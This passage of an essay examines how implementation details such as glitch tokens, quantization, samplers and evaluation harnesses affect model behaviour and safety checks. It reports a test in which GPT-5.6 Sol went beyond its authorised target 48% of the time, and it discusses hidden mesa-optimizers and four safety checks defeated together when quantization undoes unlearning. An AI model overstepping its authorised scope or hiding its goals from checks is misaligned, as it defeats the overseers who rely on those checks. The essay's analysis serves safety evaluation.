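The circuit account is the strongest of the four on glitch tokens. A researcher with the weights can read the token's row in the embedding table, follow its effect through the layers and find out what raises the logit of "distribute". Without the weights, researchers can still find the tokens, but explaining them is much harder. Using only API access, Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, checked GPT-4's vocabulary for single-token predictions with unusually low confidence and found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies, but the resulting list doesn't show how these strings cause trouble.

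Circuit methods may also have the best chance of explaining Kaya's results. Researchers already compare a model's internal values before and after fine-tuning, and they could compare a 16-bit model with its 4-bit copies the same way. If the values that separate refusal from compliance had shifted in some copies, that would explain why different rounding errors moved the refusal rate in different directions.

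The main weakness is that researchers usually study their own copy of a model, in their own software and often at a higher precision than the service uses. Their explanation applies to the service only insofar as the service runs the same computation. In gpt-oss, for example, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, so that a circuit in the original expert plays no part in the answer. If the host kept the logs that Cankaya recommends, a researcher could trace the exact computation that produced the answer a user complained about.

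A circuit also ends at the logits, so tracing the Peru question might reveal a sound path from "Peru" to a high score for "Lima" without explaining why the user saw "Cusco". That result would still help the investigation, because it would make a fault in the weights unlikely and suggest a fault in the sampler.

### Finding a model's origins from its glitches

Sometimes an account leads people to examine a failure they might otherwise have dismissed as noise. In early 2023, OpenAI offered several instruction-following models without making clear which base model (a model trained only to predict text) each one came from. janus and Pressman (2023) used glitch tokens to find out in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*.

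Their idea came from the optimizer account. Pressman wanted to detect misaligned mesa-optimizers early in training, while they were still too weak to hide, by recording how they respond to unfamiliar input. On this view, even a strange response reflects something about the model, because unfamiliar input passes through the same network as any other input. Two models with a common origin might therefore fail in the same way.

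janus asked each instruct model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted which token it strongly favoured as the start of its reply. The next step was to look up the probability that each of five base models gave the same token after the same prompt.

| Instruct model | Token and probability | Highest base model | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re", 24.4% | ada, 0.30% | 0.20% |
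| text-babbage-001 | "An", 65.2% | babbage, 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go", 11.9% | curie, 2.79% | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis", 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist", 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | 0.06% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc", 67.2% | babbage, 0.02% | 0.007% |

The match for text-curie-001 is very convincing, since curie gave "Go" almost 400 times the probability that any other base model did. The two matches with code-davinci-002 are even clearer, and they test the method, because people already knew that it was the base for both models. Code-davinci-002 gave "disperse" and "distribute" almost equal probability, and each of its descendants favored one of them. The lead for ada is small enough that chance could explain it. For text-davinci-001 and a seventh model, davinci-instruct-beta, every probability was tiny, and janus didn't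 identify a base.

One reader of the article asked for false-positive and false-negative rates, measured on models whose origins the tester knows. Those rates would be worth measuring before anyone used the method to accuse a company of copying a model.

The results show that instruct models inherit some odd behaviour from their base models, but not that the method can find dangerous goals. Another reader pointed out that the fingerprints may come from harmless differences in the random numbers used to start training, and a test for deceptive goals would have to ignore those. The optimizer account was useful here because it led to an experiment, though the experiment gave no evidence that any of these models is an optimizer.

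### A Claude reply that looked like a leak

In 2026, a user sent Claude Opus 5 a short message that seemed unfinished and got back what looked like someone else's conversation. The user's first guess, described in the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, was that Claude had revealed other people's prompts. That would have been a serious execution fault, comparable to Zhipu's bug in which one request's data overwrote another's.

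The user later proposed that Claude was acting like a base model, treating the message as the beginning of a document and writing the rest, including the user's part. The simulator account describes language models this way, and it explains details that a leak doesn't. When the message named a kind of text, such as a story, Claude usually produced that kind, whereas leaked prompts wouldn't change to suit the request. The supposed users also wrote like Claude, with many em-dashes and words such as "genuinely". When asked where the text came from, Claude consistently answered that the user had sent it.

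The message contained only ordinary words, so glitch tokens weren't the cause, and a search of the vocabulary would have found nothing. More likely, the model failed to identify where the user's turn ended, and one commenter suggested something similar.

Other people's attempts to reproduce the behaviour had mixed results:

- One person failed at first, then succeeded about 70% of the time after changing a punctuation mark.
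- Another failed in more than 30 tries on Claude's website but succeeded through the API with low reasoning effort.
- A third got it almost every time through OpenRouter with reasoning turned off.
- A fourth compared accounts on the same subscription plan and concluded that some could not show the behaviour at all, perhaps because of how Anthropic routed their requests.

At least one person reported that it later stopped working on the website. The simulator account explains what the replies contained, but not why they depended on the user's account and the route. Those differences seem to come from the served model. The behaviour also appeared in Opus 4.8 and through three different routes, so a bug in one piece of serving software is unlikely. The behaviour was probably a learned anomaly that some configurations exposed and others suppressed.

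All of this is based on forum reports. Several people received texts about mental illness and flattery, and one suggested that the model was drawing on its safety training. Another replied that people post the most striking examples, and the person who suggested this had used nearly the same wording every time. Anthropic could search its logs to find out whether any real user's text appeared, but outsiders can only judge how well each explanation fits the reports.

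### Three views of what to study

One could defend all four accounts as idealizations that leave out rounding and broken samplers, much as a physicist may leave out friction when calculating how a ball rolls down a slope. This is reasonable when the omitted effects are small or someone has measured them. It doesn't justify leaving out glitch tokens, because the model's behavior on them is part of the function the model computes. It is also risky with private models such as Claude and GPT, because outsiders can't compare the service with the weights and so can't measure the omitted effects.

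Alternatively, the accounts could be extended to cover the failures. The simulator would include its sampler, shard theory would cover the arithmetic of training, the optimizer account would treat faults as disturbances, and circuit researchers would study quantized copies. Training faults support this view best, because their effects remain in the weights. But an account with enough additions can explain any result after the fact. Nobody would have predicted from the principles of any of the four accounts that the 4-bit Llama would refuse more and the 4-bit Qwen would comply more.

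The remaining view is that researchers should study the served model, because it is what people use and what can harm them. Supporters can cite OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which observes that "evals rarely measure models in isolation" and gives the tripled scores as an example.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games that determine official results. OpenAI's researchers read its attempts and said the model "didn't appear too bright".

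They found two causes in the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported an even larger difference for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

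| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With both at max, the harness accounts for a gap of 35.9 points. The harness also affects what a researcher would conclude about reasoning effort, because scores vary by 45 points across effort settings in the Standard harness and by about three in the Provider Adapter.

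Neither score comes from a fault. According to ARC Prize, one harness measures how models compare under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores its recommended settings produce, but those settings match how people use its products. ARC Prize can also reasonably expect a generally intelligent system to decide for itself what to write down.

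Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra's score is still much higher, so the results don't support the view that only the harness matters.

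### What would decide between the views

A useful experiment would be to run several open models on several services, measure a trait such as the refusal rate, and compare how much it varies between models with how much it varies between services. Suppose three models comply with 10%, 40% and 70% of harmful requests, and each figure moves by about two points between services. The trait then depends mostly on the weights, and leaving out the service is a harmless simplification. If each figure instead moves by 40 points, a model's refusal rate means little unless the service is specified.

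Absorption needs a harder test, in which an account predicts something that an engineer's description of the fault does not. A shard theorist could study the training records of a model trained with mismatched arithmetic and predict which habits will be weaker than they should be. The theorist could then compare that model with one trained from the same starting point with matching arithmetic. If the predictions beat chance in several runs, numerical faults would belong in the theory. An explanation produced only after seeing the finished model would be much weaker evidence.

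The case for studying served models depends on whether findings about them last. If a pattern vanishes in the next version of a harness, the research is closer to product testing than to a theory of language models. If models in different harnesses keep showing similar patterns, such as losing track of a goal whenever the software deletes earlier reasoning, those patterns would be worth a general theory of their own.

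On present evidence, idealization seems the best default for claims about what the weights can do, as long as someone has checked the behaviour in a reference implementation. It's a poor default for claims about product safety, because users receive whatever the sampler and harness produce, and a dangerous answer does the same harm whichever part of the system caused it.

### When four safety checks share a blind spot

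A developer might try to strengthen a safety argument by combining the accounts. One team could try to draw out harmful characters with many prompts, as the simulator account suggests. Others could track how the model's dispositions change during training, test whether it pursues a goal in new situations, and search the weights for suspicious circuits.

Suppose each check misses a dangerous problem 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is

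0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 0.16%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that something defeats all four checks at once. The chance of missing the problem becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.052

or about 5.2%, which is 32 times as high. These figures are invented, but they show where further work would help. Halving every check's own miss rate to 10% would lower the total only from 5.2% to 5.0%. Halving the shared risk would lower it to about 2.7%.

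An implementation difference could easily be the shared cause. For example, a developer might use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, run all four checks on the 16-bit weights, and find that the model passes. If a host then serves the model at 4 bits, the knowledge could return, as knowledge of the Harry Potter novels did. All four teams may have done their work well, but they would have tested a different function from the one the public can use.

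Safety results should therefore state the configuration of every model in a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The sentence reporting these results gives Sol's configuration but not Astra's. If Astra had its safeguards on, some of the improvement could have come from the safeguards rather than the model.

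Adding a fifth check on the same research copy would barely reduce the shared 5%. A check on the deployed service, with its actual weights, template, sampler and harness, could reduce it much more. If that check caught 80% of the problems that the other four all missed, the chance of missing a dangerous one would fall from 5.2% to about 1%.
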